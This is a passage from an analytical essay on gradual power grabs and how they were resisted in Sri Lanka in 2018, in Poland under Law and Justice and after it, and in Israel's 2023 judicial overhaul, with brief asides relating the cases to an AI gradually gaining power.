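The Supreme Court had little power to force Sirisena to comply. He had promised to respect its ruling, but he had also said that he wouldn't reappoint Wickremesinghe even if all 225 MPs supported him. Three days after the judgment, he reappointed Wickremesinghe, saying he did so out of respect for parliamentary tradition. Without a majority or a lawful way to spend money, Sirisena would have gained little by holding out. MPs couldn't remove him, because impeachment needed 150 votes and Wickremesinghe had 117. Sirisena later rejected some of Wickremesinghe's cabinet choices, kept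 control of the police, and refused to appoint judges whom the Constitutional Council had recommended.

### Was this a gradual power grab?

The 2018 power grab was gradual only in its legal form. President Sirisena took three steps in two weeks, and the country heard about the first almost at once, so his opponents didn't have to wait for an event to rally around. Critics soon called his actions a "constitutional coup".

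Sirisena's moves were sudden and public, as in a coup, but it is less clear that they were plainly unlawful. He acted through notices in the official gazette, and at least some lawyers could defend them. In his petition, Sampanthan tried to remove the doubt by presenting fourteen acts as one pattern aimed at giving Rajapaksa control of the government. The judges thought it unnecessary to go through them and ruled on a single proclamation. It helped that they had a dated, signed document to annul. An AI's many small gains might leave a court with nothing comparable. On balance, the 2018 episode was close to a coup carried out with legal paperwork. It is decent evidence that legal paperwork alone doesn't protect a power grab, but because the moves were sudden, it is weak evidence that people can stop a slow one.

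Elections usually help opponents of a power grab, but here President Sirisena wanted the election and his opponents went to court to prevent it. Attanayake and Kapur thought that Rajapaksa had been almost certain, before the crisis, to make a comeback at the polls. So Sirisena's supporters had a point when they asked why the people shouldn't decide. The best answer is probably that a president who can call an election whenever his side is ahead has an unfair advantage in every election. But the court and parliament were defending a rule about when an election could be called, and many voters would have been happy with the result of breaking it.

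### The same powers, by lawful means

A year later, on 16 November 2019, voters elected Gotabaya Rajapaksa, Mahinda's brother, as president with 52% of the vote. Sirisena didn't stand, and his party supported Gotabaya. Mahinda became prime minister again before the end of the month.

On 22 October 2020 parliament passed the 20th Amendment by 156 votes to 65, six more than the two-thirds it needed. The amendment reversed most of the 19th. The president could again dismiss the prime minister and choose senior judges without anyone's approval, and he could dissolve parliament after two and a half years. Activists, civic groups and some foreign observers objected but failed to stop it.

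Sri Lanka therefore offers a rough comparison within one country. A president who grabbed powers he didn't have lost them within seven weeks, but two years later his successor asked parliament for much the same powers and got them. This fits the usual view of gradual power grabs. But the Rajapaksas had won a presidential and a parliamentary election in between, so the weakness of their opponents may explain the difference just as well, as with Bermeo's examples.

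The objections of 2020 hadn't stopped Gotabaya Rajapaksa, but mass protests over an economic collapse forced him to resign on 14 July 2022. Wickremesinghe, who was prime minister again, became acting president and then president. Chief Justice Jayantha Jayasuriya, who swore him in, had defended the dissolution as attorney general in 2018.

In May 2022, the Supreme Court heard five petitions about a bill for a 21st Amendment to the constitution, which the MP Ranjith Madduma Bandara had introduced (Supreme Court of Sri Lanka, 2023). In October, parliament instead passed a government bill that brought back the Constitutional Council. The president could still dissolve parliament after two and a half years, so the limit that the judges had enforced in 2018 did not return.

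Dissanayake, the JVP leader who had gone to court over that limit, won the presidency in September 2024. Within days he dissolved parliament, which was lawful, though about five months earlier than the 2015 rule would have allowed. His alliance then won 159 of the 225 seats. That is more than two-thirds, so it can change most of the constitution without other parties' votes. The country's democracy score has still been rising.

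## How Poland's opposition won an election on unequal terms

Law and Justice (PiS), the conservative party of Jarosław Kaczyński, governed Poland from late 2015 to December 2023. Over those eight years it changed the courts and public media, mostly through ordinary laws and appointments, then lost a scheduled election and left office. Sirisena took his three steps within two weeks, so Poland is a much better test than Sri Lanka of whether people can stop a slow power grab.

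### What PiS changed

PiS began with the Constitutional Tribunal, a court of 15 judges that can strike down laws. Szczerbiak (2026), in *What is at stake in Poland's constitutional tribunal dispute?*, traces the conflict to the last weeks of the previous parliament, when the liberal Civic Platform hurried through five appointments. The new parliament refused to recognize them and elected five judges of its own, and President Andrzej Duda, a PiS ally, swore them in. The Tribunal ruled that three of the original five appointments were lawful, so only two of the new judges could lawfully take seats. PiS kept all five, and its critics called the three in seats already lawfully filled "understudies". The government also refused to publish some of the Tribunal's rulings, which stopped them from taking effect. At the end of 2016 a PiS nominee, Julia Przyłębska, became the Tribunal's president.

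PiS turned to the ordinary courts next. The National Council of the Judiciary proposes new judges, and until 2017 judges chose 15 of its 25 members. A December 2017 law gave that choice to the Sejm, the lower house of parliament, where PiS had a majority. A second law created a Disciplinary Chamber in the Supreme Court that could suspend judges and lift their immunity from prosecution. The Chamber suspended Paweł Juszczyszyn, a judge who had demanded to see which of his colleagues had backed the candidates for the new Council.

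PiS moved even faster on public television and radio. From January 2016 a minister could appoint and dismiss their managers, and later that year a new council with a PiS majority took over that power.

PiS had a case for these changes. It said the outgoing parliament had tried to keep its influence after losing an election, and that the Tribunal exceeded its powers when it judged the replacements. The first complaint was partly right, because the Tribunal itself found two of Civic Platform's five appointments unlawful. PiS also described judges as a closed caste that chose its own members and had never properly answered for its conduct under communism. Polish courts were slow, and politicians help choose judges in Germany and Spain as well. Earlier governments had also influenced public television, and much of the private press was hostile to PiS.

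These are reasonable arguments for changing how Poland appoints judges. They might justify replacing two of the five, but they don't justify ignoring a court's ruling about the other three.

### Why there was still an election to win

Sato and colleagues found that elections tend to weaken last, after courts, parliaments and the press. Poland roughly fits this order, although its public television lost its independence early. The National Election Commission consisted of nine judges until 2020, when parties in parliament began to nominate seven of its members. PiS made its main changes to the election code only in March 2023.

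One reason for this order may be the number of people involved. PiS could control the Tribunal by filling eight posts. More than 31,000 local commissions ran the 2023 election, most with seven to 13 members, and much of the opposition could put people on them. To falsify a national count, a party would need help from thousands of strangers, any of whom might talk. Elected leaders also need elections more than they need independent courts, because winning is their best answer to critics. PiS had won parliamentary elections in 2015 and 2019 and the presidency in 2020, so it could reasonably expect to win again.

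Opponents can't count on this late chance, though. Of the 69 declines that Sato and colleagues studied, 62 ended in the breakdown of democracy. They didn't measure the time between steps, so elections might outlast the courts by ten years or by one. They also found that elections have tended to deteriorate earlier in declines since 1994 than in older ones. The study left out twelve declines that were still under way at the end of 2021, presumably including Poland's.

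### How unequal the contest was

The Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe observed the election through its Office for Democratic Institutions and Human Rights (ODIHR). ODIHR (2024) called the election competitive but found that PiS had a clear advantage from its influence over state resources and public media. Public television gave every party its free airtime, but its news programs promoted PiS and presented the most prominent opposition leader as a threat to national security.

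PiS also held a referendum on election day, with questions about migrants, the fence on the Belarus border, the sale of state assets and the retirement age, all themes of its own campaign. Loose rules on referendum spending let foundations belonging to state-owned companies campaign on the same themes without their spending counting towards the party's limit. Several opposition leaders called for a boycott. Only about 41% of voters took part, too few to make the result binding, although 74% voted in the election held at the same polling stations.

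Other measures focused on the countryside, where PiS was strongest. Officials opened 3,872 new polling stations, 98% of them in rural areas, and towns had to provide free transport where there was none. Making it easier for villagers to vote is defensible in itself, but the government's turnout competition is harder to defend. It offered 1 million złoty for renovating fire stations to the small municipality with the highest turnout in each of 314 districts.

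The local commissions were less balanced than the law intended. Thirty-one electoral committees that ran no candidates supplied 38,459 poll workers, and many people told ODIHR that some of these committees were aligned with PiS. The Sejm also ignored the election commission's proposal to move seats between constituencies to match the population. Parliament had done the same before the 2015 election, when Civic Platform was in power.

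A member of the observers' delegation said in ODIHR's first statement that control of the courts and public media had "tilted the playing field". But opposition candidates campaigned freely, and most of the private media that ODIHR monitored criticized the government. Civic groups ran their own parallel counts. Polish citizen observers, in EPDE's *Overall efficient conduct of elections amidst an uneven playing field*, reported no incidents serious enough to affect the result. The count seems to have been honest despite the unfair campaign, and the opposition's other efforts would have failed without that.

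### Votes, seats and three lists

PiS came first on 15 October 2023 with 35.4% of the vote, but its 194 seats in the 460-seat Sejm fell short of the 231 needed for a majority. Civic Coalition, the alliance around Civic Platform, won 30.7% and 157 seats. Third Way, an alliance of a farmers' party and a new centrist party, won 14.4% and 65 seats, and the New Left won 8.6% and 26 seats. Together the three had 53.7% of the vote and 248 seats. The far-right Confederation won the remaining 18.

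The two earlier elections show how little the result depended on PiS losing its own voters.

| Election | Turnout | Votes for PiS | PiS share | Votes for lists that won no seats | PiS seats |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2015 | 50.9% | 5.7 million | 37.6% | 17% | 235 |
| 2019 | 61.7% | 8.1 million | 43.6% | 1% | 235 |
| 2023 | 74.4% | 7.6 million | 35.4% | 4% | 194 |

PiS won almost two million more votes when it lost power in 2023 than when it gained power in 2015. In 2015 it owed its majority largely to the election rules. A party needs 5% of the national vote to enter the Sejm, and a coalition needs 8%. A coalition of left-wing parties won 7.6%, so it got no seats, and the larger parties shared the seats it would have had.

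The seat formula also favours large lists. In 2019 the main liberal, left-wing and farmers' lists together won 48.5% of the vote but only 213 seats, while PiS won 235 with 43.6%. Many opposition supporters therefore wanted a single list in 2023, which would have won more seats than three separate lists with the same total vote.

Opponents of a single list argued that it would lose some of the votes that separate lists could win. A churchgoing farmer who was tired of PiS might vote for Third Way, but perhaps not for a list that also included the New Left and Donald Tusk, Civic Platform's leader. The three groups kept separate lists and promised before the election to govern together if they won enough seats. People who disagreed about abortion or taxes could vote for different parties and still help to remove the government. For the Senate, where the candidate with the most votes in each district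 wins, the groups agreed on joint candidates and took 66 of the 100 seats.

The opposition won with three lists, but nobody can show that it needed them. A single list could have received a few percentage points less than the three combined and probably still have beaten PiS. But Hungary's opposition lost with a single list in 2022, though under different rules. Running three lists was also risky, because Third Way counted as a coalition and so needed 8% of the vote to enter parliament, and some polls had put it not far above that. If it had missed the threshold, as the left did in 2015, PiS might well have stayed in power with Confederation's help.

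### What brought people out

Between 2019 and 2023 the three opposition groups gained about 2.6 million votes, while PiS lost about 400,000. Valid votes rose by more than three million in total. Turnout among people under 30 rose from about 46% to 69%, according to Ipsos's exit polls. So new and returning voters probably contributed more to the opposition's victory than people who had abandoned PiS did, although national totals don't show how many people switched sides in each direction.

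It is much harder to say what persuaded them to vote. One possible reason is the Tribunal's ruling of 22 October 2020 that abortion because of severe fetal defects was unconstitutional. Nearly all legal abortions in Poland had been on those grounds. Police estimated that 430,000 people protested on a single day the following week, and support for PiS in the polls fell sharply that autumn. For five years the fight over the Tribunal had mattered mainly to lawyers and committed opponents, but the ruling showed everyone else how control of the court could affect them.

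The timing of PiS's fall in the polls makes it plausible that the ruling contributed. But the pandemic was getting worse in the same weeks, and PiS had just angered farmers with an animal welfare bill. The election was also three years away. The ruling may well help explain why so many young people voted in 2023, but turnout figures alone can't show that it does.

The law on Russian influence was the closest PiS came to a plain attack on the election itself. It took effect on 31 May 2023, much nearer the vote, and set up a commission that could have barred people from public office. Opponents called the law "Lex Tusk" because they expected Tusk to be its first target. The European Commission began legal action on 8 June, and parliament later removed the power to disqualify people.

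Tusk had already called a march in Warsaw for 4 June. The leaders of Third Way had planned to stay away but joined after Duda signed the law. City officials, who were on Tusk's side, estimated the crowd at 500,000, and other counts were lower. A second march on 1 October also drew hundreds of thousands. In the terms of the earlier example, the law was a rallying event because it gave rival parties a reason to appear together, which let anyone watching see that the opposition was large.

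It is unclear whether the marches won the opposition any votes. Civic Coalition rose in the polls after June, but Third Way fell, so some of Civic Coalition's gain came from within the opposition. People who march against a government have usually already decided to vote against it. The marches may have mattered more by persuading opposition supporters that their side could win.

Inflation is the strongest rival explanation. It peaked at 18.4% in February 2023 and was still about 8% in September. The economy was a main topic at the campaign events that ODIHR attended. PiS also faced a scandal over work visas, and a deputy foreign minister lost his job over it. A party that has governed for eight years, with high prices, can expect to lose votes even if it leaves the courts alone. The election results don't show how many votes PiS lost for these reasons and how many it lost because of anger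 about the rule of law.

Judges and journalists probably contributed indirectly to the opposition's victory. The judges didn't stop PiS, but they slowed it down in places and kept its treatment of the courts in the news. In 2018, when a new law cut the retirement age for Supreme Court judges from 70 to 65, the court's president, Małgorzata Gersdorf, kept coming to work. The EU's Court of Justice ordered Poland to suspend the law, and PiS gave way. Koblischke (2023), in *Vereint die Autokraten besiegen?*, notes that Polish judges sought out the Court of Justice and the European Commission as allies. He still describes the damage to Poland's courts as unusually intense and lasting, in contrast to Romania, where opponents averted such damage between 2017 and 2019.

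Voters who distrusted state television could watch private channels instead. In 2021 PiS's majority passed a bill that would have forced the American owner of TVN, the largest critical broadcaster, to sell its controlling stake. President Duda, a PiS ally, vetoed it. It is not known how many votes PiS lost because of the veto.

### The EU's fines and withheld money

To put pressure on Poland, the European Commission started the procedure under Article 7 of the EU treaty in 2017. The procedure can end with a country losing its vote in EU decisions, but every other member has to agree at one stage, and Hungary had promised to protect Poland. The Commission also sued Poland in the EU's Court of Justice. In October 2021 the court fined Poland €1 million a day for failing to suspend the Disciplinary Chamber, and in 2023 it halved the fine.

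The largest sums were in the EU's pandemic recovery fund. In June 2022 member states approved a plan worth about €35 billion for Poland, on condition that it first changed how it disciplined judges. PiS replaced the Disciplinary Chamber with a new one the next month, but this didn't satisfy the Commission. In early 2023 parliament passed a further bill to release the money, which was PiS's best chance of getting it. Duda sent the bill to the Tribunal, which couldn't assemble enough judges to hear the case because some of the judges PiS had appointed disputed whether Przyłębska's term as president had ended.

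Withholding money produced late and incomplete concessions, but its effect on voters is much less clear. Tusk promised to get the money released, and Civic Coalition campaigned for better relations with the EU, but PiS could accuse the EU of blackmailing Poland. In February 2024, two months after Tusk took office, the Commission cleared the way for Poland to receive up to €137 billion in recovery and regional funds. The new government had presented a plan for the courts but hadn't yet got its main laws past Duda, so people on the right had some reason to say that the EU had been waiting for a change of government as well as a change of law.

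### How many voters punish undemocratic behaviour

Unlike the people in Yeung's experiment, Polish voters who wanted PiS out had to help another party. Their choice was more like the one Graham and Svolik studied in 2020. Graham and Svolik showed Americans pairs of imaginary state legislature candidates whose parties and policies varied. Some candidates also took an undemocratic position, such as ignoring court rulings by judges from the other party. These candidates lost about 12% of the vote on average, but only about 3.5% in pairings that resembled real elections, where candidates of different parties also have different policies.

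In 2023, Svolik and three co-authors reported similar experiments in seven European countries, including Poland. Supporters of right-wing parties with illiberal views were generally the most willing to accept undemocratic candidates.

The vote totals are compatible with this. After eight years of conflict over the courts, PiS still won about 95% as many votes as in 2019. If few of its supporters punished it, the opposition had to find its majority elsewhere, and the rise in turnout suggests it did. But these experiments require people to choose one of two candidates, or at least to compare them, so they reveal little about people who would otherwise have stayed at home, who mattered most in 2023.

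### A date that everyone knew

Poland's constitution requires a parliamentary election every four years, so the opposition could organize without a coup-like trigger, which Poland never had. The parties had time to negotiate, and voters could judge eight years of steps together, so nobody had to decide which single bill to resist.

PiS also had to accept the result. Duda first let the sitting prime minister, Mateusz Morawiecki, try to form a government, and the Sejm did not vote him down until 11 December. Tusk took office two days later. In January 2024 the Supreme Court chamber that certifies elections, which PiS had created in 2017, declared the result valid. Its judges may have been more independent than critics feared, or the opposition's 54-seat lead over PiS may have left little room for dispute.

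### A majority without the presidency

Tusk's coalition could pass laws but couldn't make President Duda sign them. Overriding a veto takes three-fifths of the votes in the Sejm, or 276 if everyone attends, and the coalition had 248. It hoped that Duda's successor would be friendlier. But on 1 June 2025, twenty months after voters removed PiS from government, Karol Nawrocki, whom PiS supported, won the presidency with 50.9% of the vote. He could use the veto to protect much of what PiS had built.

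The coalition therefore tried to get around the president. In December 2023 its culture minister dismissed the managers of state television and radio by exercising an owner's powers over the companies, although a law passed under PiS gave that decision to the media council. When Duda vetoed money for the broadcasters, the minister put them into liquidation, which let him keep control. Even some critics of PiS doubted that this was lawful. Like PiS in 2016, the coalition also refused to publish the Tribunal's rulings.

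Judges were a harder problem, because presidents had appointed well over 2,000 of them through the Council that PiS changed. If all their appointments are invalid, their judgments in divorces, debts and criminal trials may be invalid too. Many of these judges were also ordinary lawyers seeking a promotion. But if they all stay, PiS keeps much of what it gained. In late November 2026, a bill that the government calls its solution was still waiting for Nawrocki's signature. The European Court of Human Rights had resumed work on more than 1,600 complaints about Polish courts, according to Europa Press' *El Tribunal Constitucional de Polonia suspende a su expresidente*.

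### The struggle for the Tribunal in 2026

At first the new majority left vacancies on the Tribunal unfilled. In March 2026 it began electing judges, and by September it had chosen eight, enough for a majority of the 15. Nawrocki refused to swear in five of them. According to stol.it's *Polens Präsident*, his motive was political, because judges from the PiS years would have become the minority. The five instead took their oaths in parliament before a notary, but the Tribunal's president, Bogdan Święczkowski, a former prosecutor close to PiS, wouldn't let them work. Notes from Poland's *Polish constitutional court officials charged with preventing entry of new judges* (2026) reported that by late September Tribunal officials faced charges for keeping new judges out.

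On the evening of 30 October the new judges entered the building with an escort from the state protection service. Anna Korwin-Piotrowska, one of the five, suspended Święczkowski and his deputy for a month and took charge. PiS supporters gathered outside, and the government sent police. Nawrocki turned back from a trip to Senegal and scuffled with the judges when he tried to get in. He accused the government of exploiting his absence and the All Saints' holiday.

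The two sides disagreed on how many judges the Tribunal had, and so on whether the meeting Korwin-Piotrowska called had a quorum. The rules require two-thirds of the judges to attend, and eight did. If the Tribunal had 15 judges, she needed ten. Her supporters excluded the two suspended men and the last "understudy", which left 12 judges and made eight enough.

The government argues that a court PiS filled unlawfully can't be allowed to decide whether anyone may repair it. Szczerbiak explains that the government relies on European rulings that the Tribunal, in its old form, was not a lawful court. It also says the president's part in the oath is ceremonial, so he can't use it to veto parliament's choice. PiS and Nawrocki, who call the takeover a coup, reply that judges must take the oath before the president and that a government can't choose which rulings to obey. The European Commission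 said parliament had the right to appoint the judges (Euronews, *EU Commission*, 2026), but that doesn't settle whether they could take office without the president.

The government seems right that a president shouldn't be able to nullify parliament's choice of judges by declining to attend a ceremony. Its case is weaker for letting one of the disputed judges remove the man who disputed her status. ČT24's *Nawrockého „sabotáže“ a Tuskovo řešení „silou“. Ústavní krize trvá už dekádu* quotes Michal Lebduška, a Czech analyst, who called Tusk's steps borderline at the very least. In one evening, PiS's opponents gave its supporters a more obvious moment to resist than they themselves had been given in eight years of PiS rule.

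Each side then found judges who agreed with it. A Supreme Court chamber annulled the suspension, but police still kept both men out, according to Gândul's *Bătălia pentru controlul Tribunalului Constituțional din Polonia continuă*. In mid-November the Tribunal's new leadership lifted Święczkowski's immunity from prosecution but refused to let prosecutors detain him. The central bank froze the Tribunal's accounts because it couldn't tell who was allowed to spend the money, according to The Straits Times' *Polish Constitutional Tribunal judges strip immunity from contested tribunal president*.

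On 26 November a three-judge disciplinary panel suspended Święczkowski for another 12 months. The panel also ruled that the takeover had been lawful because he had paralysed the court, according to OKO.press' *TK zawiesił prezesa Święczkowskiego na 12 miesięcy* (2026). But the panel belonged to the Tribunal that Korwin-Piotrowska now ran, so its ruling is unlikely to persuade anyone who thought she had no right to be there.

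Müller reports in *Autocracy vs. democracy* that the Bertelsmann Foundation's 2026 index still counts Poland as a democratic turnaround, though its long-term success is far from certain. That judgment is fair for the 2023 election, in which Poles removed a government that had weighted the contest in its own favour, without needing a crisis to do so. But Poland has not yet regained a constitutional court that both main parties accept. If PiS wins the parliamentary election due in 2027, the new government could cite the events of October 2026 as a precedent for removing the judges it dislikes.

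## How strikes and refusal to serve stopped most of Israel's judicial overhaul

Israel's government announced its changes to the courts in a single evening, whereas Poland's Law and Justice party had spread its own over several years. On 29 December 2022, Benjamin Netanyahu, who was on trial for corruption, formed a coalition of right-wing and ultra-Orthodox parties with 64 of the 120 seats in the Knesset, Israel's parliament. On 4 January 2023, his justice minister, Yariv Levin, presented a plan to limit the powers of the Supreme Court and of the government's own lawyers. The plan was a reform to its supporters and a coup to many of its opponents. By the end of March, demonstrators, strikers and military reservists had made Netanyahu suspend the most important bill.

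### Four changes in one plan

Levin wanted to change how Israel appoints judges. A committee of nine chose them: three Supreme Court judges, two lawyers from the Israel Bar Association, two ministers and two members of the Knesset. Appointing someone to the Supreme Court took seven votes, so any three members could block an appointment. His plan would have let the governing coalition appoint and promote judges without anyone else's agreement.

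He also wanted to limit the court's power to strike down laws. Israel has a series of Basic Laws instead of a single constitution. The Knesset can mostly pass them like any other law, but the courts treat them as superior. Under the plan, 61 members of the Knesset could have overridden a ruling that struck down a law, and no court could have reviewed a Basic Law. A coalition could then have protected almost any law from the courts by naming it a Basic Law.

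The other two changes affected ministers' decisions. Judges could annul a decision as unreasonable if a minister had given some consideration far too much or too little weight. Levin proposed to end this power over elected officials but keep it over civil servants. He also proposed to give politicians more say in choosing the government's lawyers, and to let ministers ignore the lawyers' advice. In Israel, the attorney general's legal opinion binds the government unless a court rules otherwise.

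Levin's supporters argued that judges had taken much of this power themselves. Until the 1980s the Supreme Court mostly heard petitions from people whom the state had harmed personally. It then began to accept them from anyone who claimed that the government had broken the law, including on questions that politicians used to settle. Around the same time it widened the reasonableness test, which had covered only absurd or arbitrary decisions. The court later used the wider test to make Prime Minister Yitzhak Rabin dismiss a minister charged with corruption, although no law required the dismissal. In 1995 it held that it could strike down laws that conflicted with two Basic Laws from 1992, and has since struck down 24 laws or parts of laws. Voters couldn't remove the judges or lawyers who now made the final decisions.

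Simcha Rothman, who steered the plan through the Knesset's constitution committee, still calls it "inconceivable that judges should have a veto over who joins them" (Rosenberg 2026, *Knesset moves to dismantle Netanyahu government’s judicial reforms*). The judges did have a veto, but so did the politicians, who held four of the nine seats on the committee that selected judges, so in practice each side needed the other's agreement.

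Opponents replied that Israel has few other checks on a government. Parliament has one chamber, which the governing coalition normally controls. Israel isn't a federation, and no equivalent of the European Court of Human Rights can overrule it. Poland's government faced a president who could veto laws, although he was friendly to it, and a European court that could fine it.

The overhaul's supporters had a fair complaint about how the court gained its powers. That complaint might justify a narrower reasonableness test, or a selection committee in which judges can't block a candidate by themselves, but it doesn't justify letting one coalition choose the judges, overrule them with 61 votes and disregard its own lawyers.

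### Why it mattered that Levin announced everything together

Each part of the plan would have weakened a safeguard against the others. Someone who didn't mind politicians choosing judges might still have relied on the attorney general to stop an unlawful order, and someone who disliked the attorney general's power might have relied on the court, but Levin proposed to weaken both. The plan's ambition was probably much of why so many people resisted it, because announcing every part together made the harm look larger and made it common knowledge on the same day.

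Levin seems to have chosen this approach deliberately. According to i24NEWS's *בג"ץ בצו על תנאי ללוין*, he told a conference in February 2026 that he had put the reform forward with great force because a public figure should tell people the truth. He said he wanted to tear off masks so that people could see why the system needed correcting. This is a respectable reason, but acting on it made his plan much easier to oppose. A government that cared more about avoiding resistance would probably have proposed less at a time.

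The announcement also makes Israel a less gradual case than Poland, because opponents learned of the whole programme before most of it had become law. Opponents of a gradual power grab usually can't expect that warning. Every step still had to pass through parliament and nobody used force, so there was no coup-like event to trigger resistance.

### Months of demonstrations

By late September 2023, opponents had held 1,816 demonstrations in about 200 places, according to *The Opposition to the Judicial Overhaul*, a review by Israel's Institute for National Security Studies. The police counted more than seven million participants, and the organizers more than ten million. These totals count the same people many times, since Israel has fewer than ten million inhabitants. Even the police figure averages close to 200,000 people a week, or about 2% of the population. Only 3.2% of the demonstrations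 involved violence.

INSS counted about 70 demonstrations in support of the government. That count understates the plan's support, because one of the rallies, in Jerusalem in April, drew about 200,000 people, according to Israeli media, and people who have just won an election have less reason to march.

The organizers campaigned only on the separation of powers, the rule of law and independent courts, and opposition politicians rarely spoke from the stage. People who disagreed about religion, taxes or the occupation of the West Bank could therefore march together, much as Poland's opposition parties could cooperate while running separate lists of candidates.

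Demonstrations alone didn't stop the legislation. After eleven Saturdays of protest, the coalition was still preparing to hold a final vote on judicial appointments in the last week of March. On 23 March it passed a law that restricted the grounds for declaring a prime minister unfit for office. Opponents thought the coalition had written the law to protect Netanyahu.

### Pilots, programmers and unions

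Technology firms were among the first to withdraw cooperation. Their workers held short strikes from January, and several companies announced that they would move money out of the country. Technology accounts for about half of Israel's exports, so the government had reason to worry. But investment in technology was falling in many countries in 2023, so it is hard to tell how much of the damage in Israel came from the overhaul. Companies that move their money may also be trying to protect themselves more than to change a law.

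The reservists probably had more leverage. Israel's air force depends on them for much of its flying and training, and many keep volunteering after they are no longer required to serve. They have to fly regularly to stay fit for combat, so commanders notice within weeks if they stay away. In early March, 37 of the 40 reserve pilots in one F-15 squadron said they would miss a day of training. They attended after talks with their commanders, but the threat had shown how vulnerable the air force was to a refusal to serve. Other reservists, including some in intelligence and special forces units, made similar announcements. The best-known protest group, Brothers in Arms, consisted of military veterans.

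Most of the reservists who refused to serve were declining to volunteer rather than disobeying an order. They risked much less than a conscript who refused to report, and could tell themselves and others that they weren't mutineers. Pilots also had leverage because training a replacement takes years. Workers whom an AI can replace might not have that leverage.

The government accused the reservists of blackmail, and it had a fair point. If pilots can refuse to serve because a government changes the courts, right-wing soldiers can refuse because it evacuates settlements. An elected government shouldn't need its air force's consent to pass a law. The reservists answered that they had agreed to serve a democracy, and that a government unchecked by judges might give them orders they couldn't lawfully carry out. Whether that answer is good enough depends heavily on how dangerous the plan was,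 and the two sides disagreed about that.

The main trade union federation, the Histadrut, stayed out of the conflict for almost three months. It had about 800,000 members, many of whom voted for Netanyahu's Likud party, and its chairman, Arnon Bar-David, was on good terms with several Likud politicians. A strike call could have split the union, and it isn't clear how many members would have joined a strike in January.

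### 25 to 27 March 2023

On Saturday 25 March, while Netanyahu was visiting London, Defence Minister Yoav Gallant called on television for a pause in the legislation. Gallant belonged to Likud and supported changing the courts, but he said the dispute had spread into the army and endangered the country's security. Two other Likud members of the Knesset backed him. If all three withheld their votes, the coalition would have only 61.

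Netanyahu's office announced on Sunday evening that he had dismissed Gallant. Within hours, huge crowds were in the streets, though no one had planned a demonstration for that night. They blocked Tel Aviv's main highway and gathered outside Netanyahu's home in Jerusalem. The universities announced that they would close.

On Monday morning President Isaac Herzog, whose office is mostly ceremonial, urged the government to stop. Bar-David then called a general strike, with the heads of some of Israel's largest companies beside him. Departures from the main airport halted, hospitals treated only urgent cases, and ports, banks and shopping centres closed. Diplomats joined the strike. Meanwhile, the coalition had readied the appointments bill for a final Knesset vote at short notice.

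Netanyahu announced that evening that he would delay the bill until the next parliamentary session to allow negotiations. He had promised his far-right partner Itamar Ben-Gvir a national guard to keep him in the coalition. The Histadrut ended the strike, and two weeks later Netanyahu said that Gallant, who had never received formal notice of his dismissal, would stay.

### What the dismissal added

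The dismissal was lawful, but it was the clearest rallying event in the conflict. This was partly because people who had no opinion about how judges were selected could still be alarmed that the prime minister had fired his defense minister for warning him about a threat to the country's security.

The dismissal provoked people who were already organized. INSS found that the number of demonstrations peaked on the eve of the dismissal, so by that measure the movement was at its largest before Netanyahu acted. The movement gained new participants on 26 and 27 March, when the Histadrut and employers joined. Because employers took part, workers risked much less than they would have by striking against them. Strikers that Monday could also see that the airport and the banks had stopped.

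The reservists helped cause the dismissal that people rallied against. Gallant spoke out because of what was happening in the army, and Netanyahu dismissed him for it. Withdrawing cooperation can therefore work by frightening someone inside the government, even before it stops anything from functioning. It is hard to say whether the strike would have happened without the dismissal. Netanyahu could have ignored Gallant's speech for a few days and held the vote, and opponents can't count on a leader to make a mistake like dismissing him.

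The following July offers a rough comparison. After negotiations at Herzog's residence failed, the coalition brought forward a bill to stop courts from overturning decisions by the cabinet and ministers as unreasonable. Demonstrations grew again. More than 1,100 air force reservists, over 400 of them pilots, said they would stop volunteering if the bill passed. About 150 large companies closed for a day. But the Histadrut tried to negotiate a compromise and didn't call a general strike. On 24 July, the Knesset passed the bill 64 to 0 after the opposition walked out.

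The difference between March and July suggests that Gallant's dismissal mattered, since more reservists were threatening to leave in July. But the July bill was much narrower than the original plan. The government could say that it removed only one of several grounds for annulling a decision, and Gallant voted for it. We can't tell from one comparison how much the bill passed because there was no rallying event and how much because it was a smaller step.

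A sudden event and a general strike aren't always enough to make a government back down. In September 2024, after Hamas killed six hostages in Gaza, the Histadrut called another strike to press the government to agree to a deal for the remaining hostages. A labour court considered the strike political and ordered people back to work the afternoon it began. The government kept to its policy, and this time Netanyahu had no bill he could postpone.

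### The court and the war

All 15 Supreme Court judges heard the petitions against the July law, the first time the full court had heard a case together. On 1 January 2024 they struck the law down by eight votes to seven. Twelve of the 15 also held that the court could review Basic Laws in extreme cases, the opposite of what Levin had wanted. Two of the eight judges in the majority had retired in October and could vote only because Israeli law gave them three months to finish their cases. Without them, the July law would have survived by seven votes to six.

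By then the country was at war. On 7 October 2023 Hamas attacked southern Israel, killing about 1,200 people and taking about 240 hostages. Protest groups told reservists to report for duty, and the reservists did. Five days after the attack, an opposition party joined an emergency government on condition that the government freeze all legislation unrelated to the war.

The war therefore played a large part in ending the 2023 plan, because it kept the government from immediately trying again. Resistance is why so little had passed by October. The protests had stopped the appointments bill in March, and Netanyahu said in June that he had dropped the override clause. Without the war, he might have revived the appointments bill that autumn, and nobody knows whether a second general strike would have followed.

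Some Israelis also blame the resistance, or the overhaul itself, for the attack. They argue that Hamas saw a divided country whose reservists were threatening not to serve, and that the dispute made the army less ready. The timing makes the first claim plausible, but how much the dispute influenced Hamas is very hard to establish. A threat to stop defending a country can harm everyone in it, including the threat's supporters.

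### The parts that came back

Two parts of the plan returned later, one at a time. Even before they did, Levin could influence the courts by refusing to convene the selection committee, which he chaired and often declined to call. These refusals gave opponents no bill or vote to fight. On 31 May 2026 the Supreme Court ordered him to start filling vacancies in the district courts, after a gap of about a year and a half. Israel National News' *Supreme Court Order* reports that he called the order illegal and said that judges who wanted to run the committee should stand for election. By that summer the Supreme Court had 11 judges instead of 15.

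In March 2025 the Knesset passed a new law on judicial selection, to take effect after the next election. It would replace the Bar Association's two representatives on the selection committee with two lawyers, one chosen by the coalition and one by the opposition. Rosenberg explains that a Supreme Court appointment would need five votes instead of seven, including at least one from the coalition's side and one from the opposition's. The three judges on the committee would lose their joint veto.

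The law was milder than the 2023 version because the coalition couldn't appoint a Supreme Court judge alone. Foreign Minister Gideon Sa'ar, who had opposed the overhaul in 2023, helped write it. But politicians and the lawyers they chose would have six of the committee's nine seats, so they could appoint candidates even if every judge on the committee thought them unsuitable. Critics also expected the parties to trade appointments, with each side getting judges of its own.

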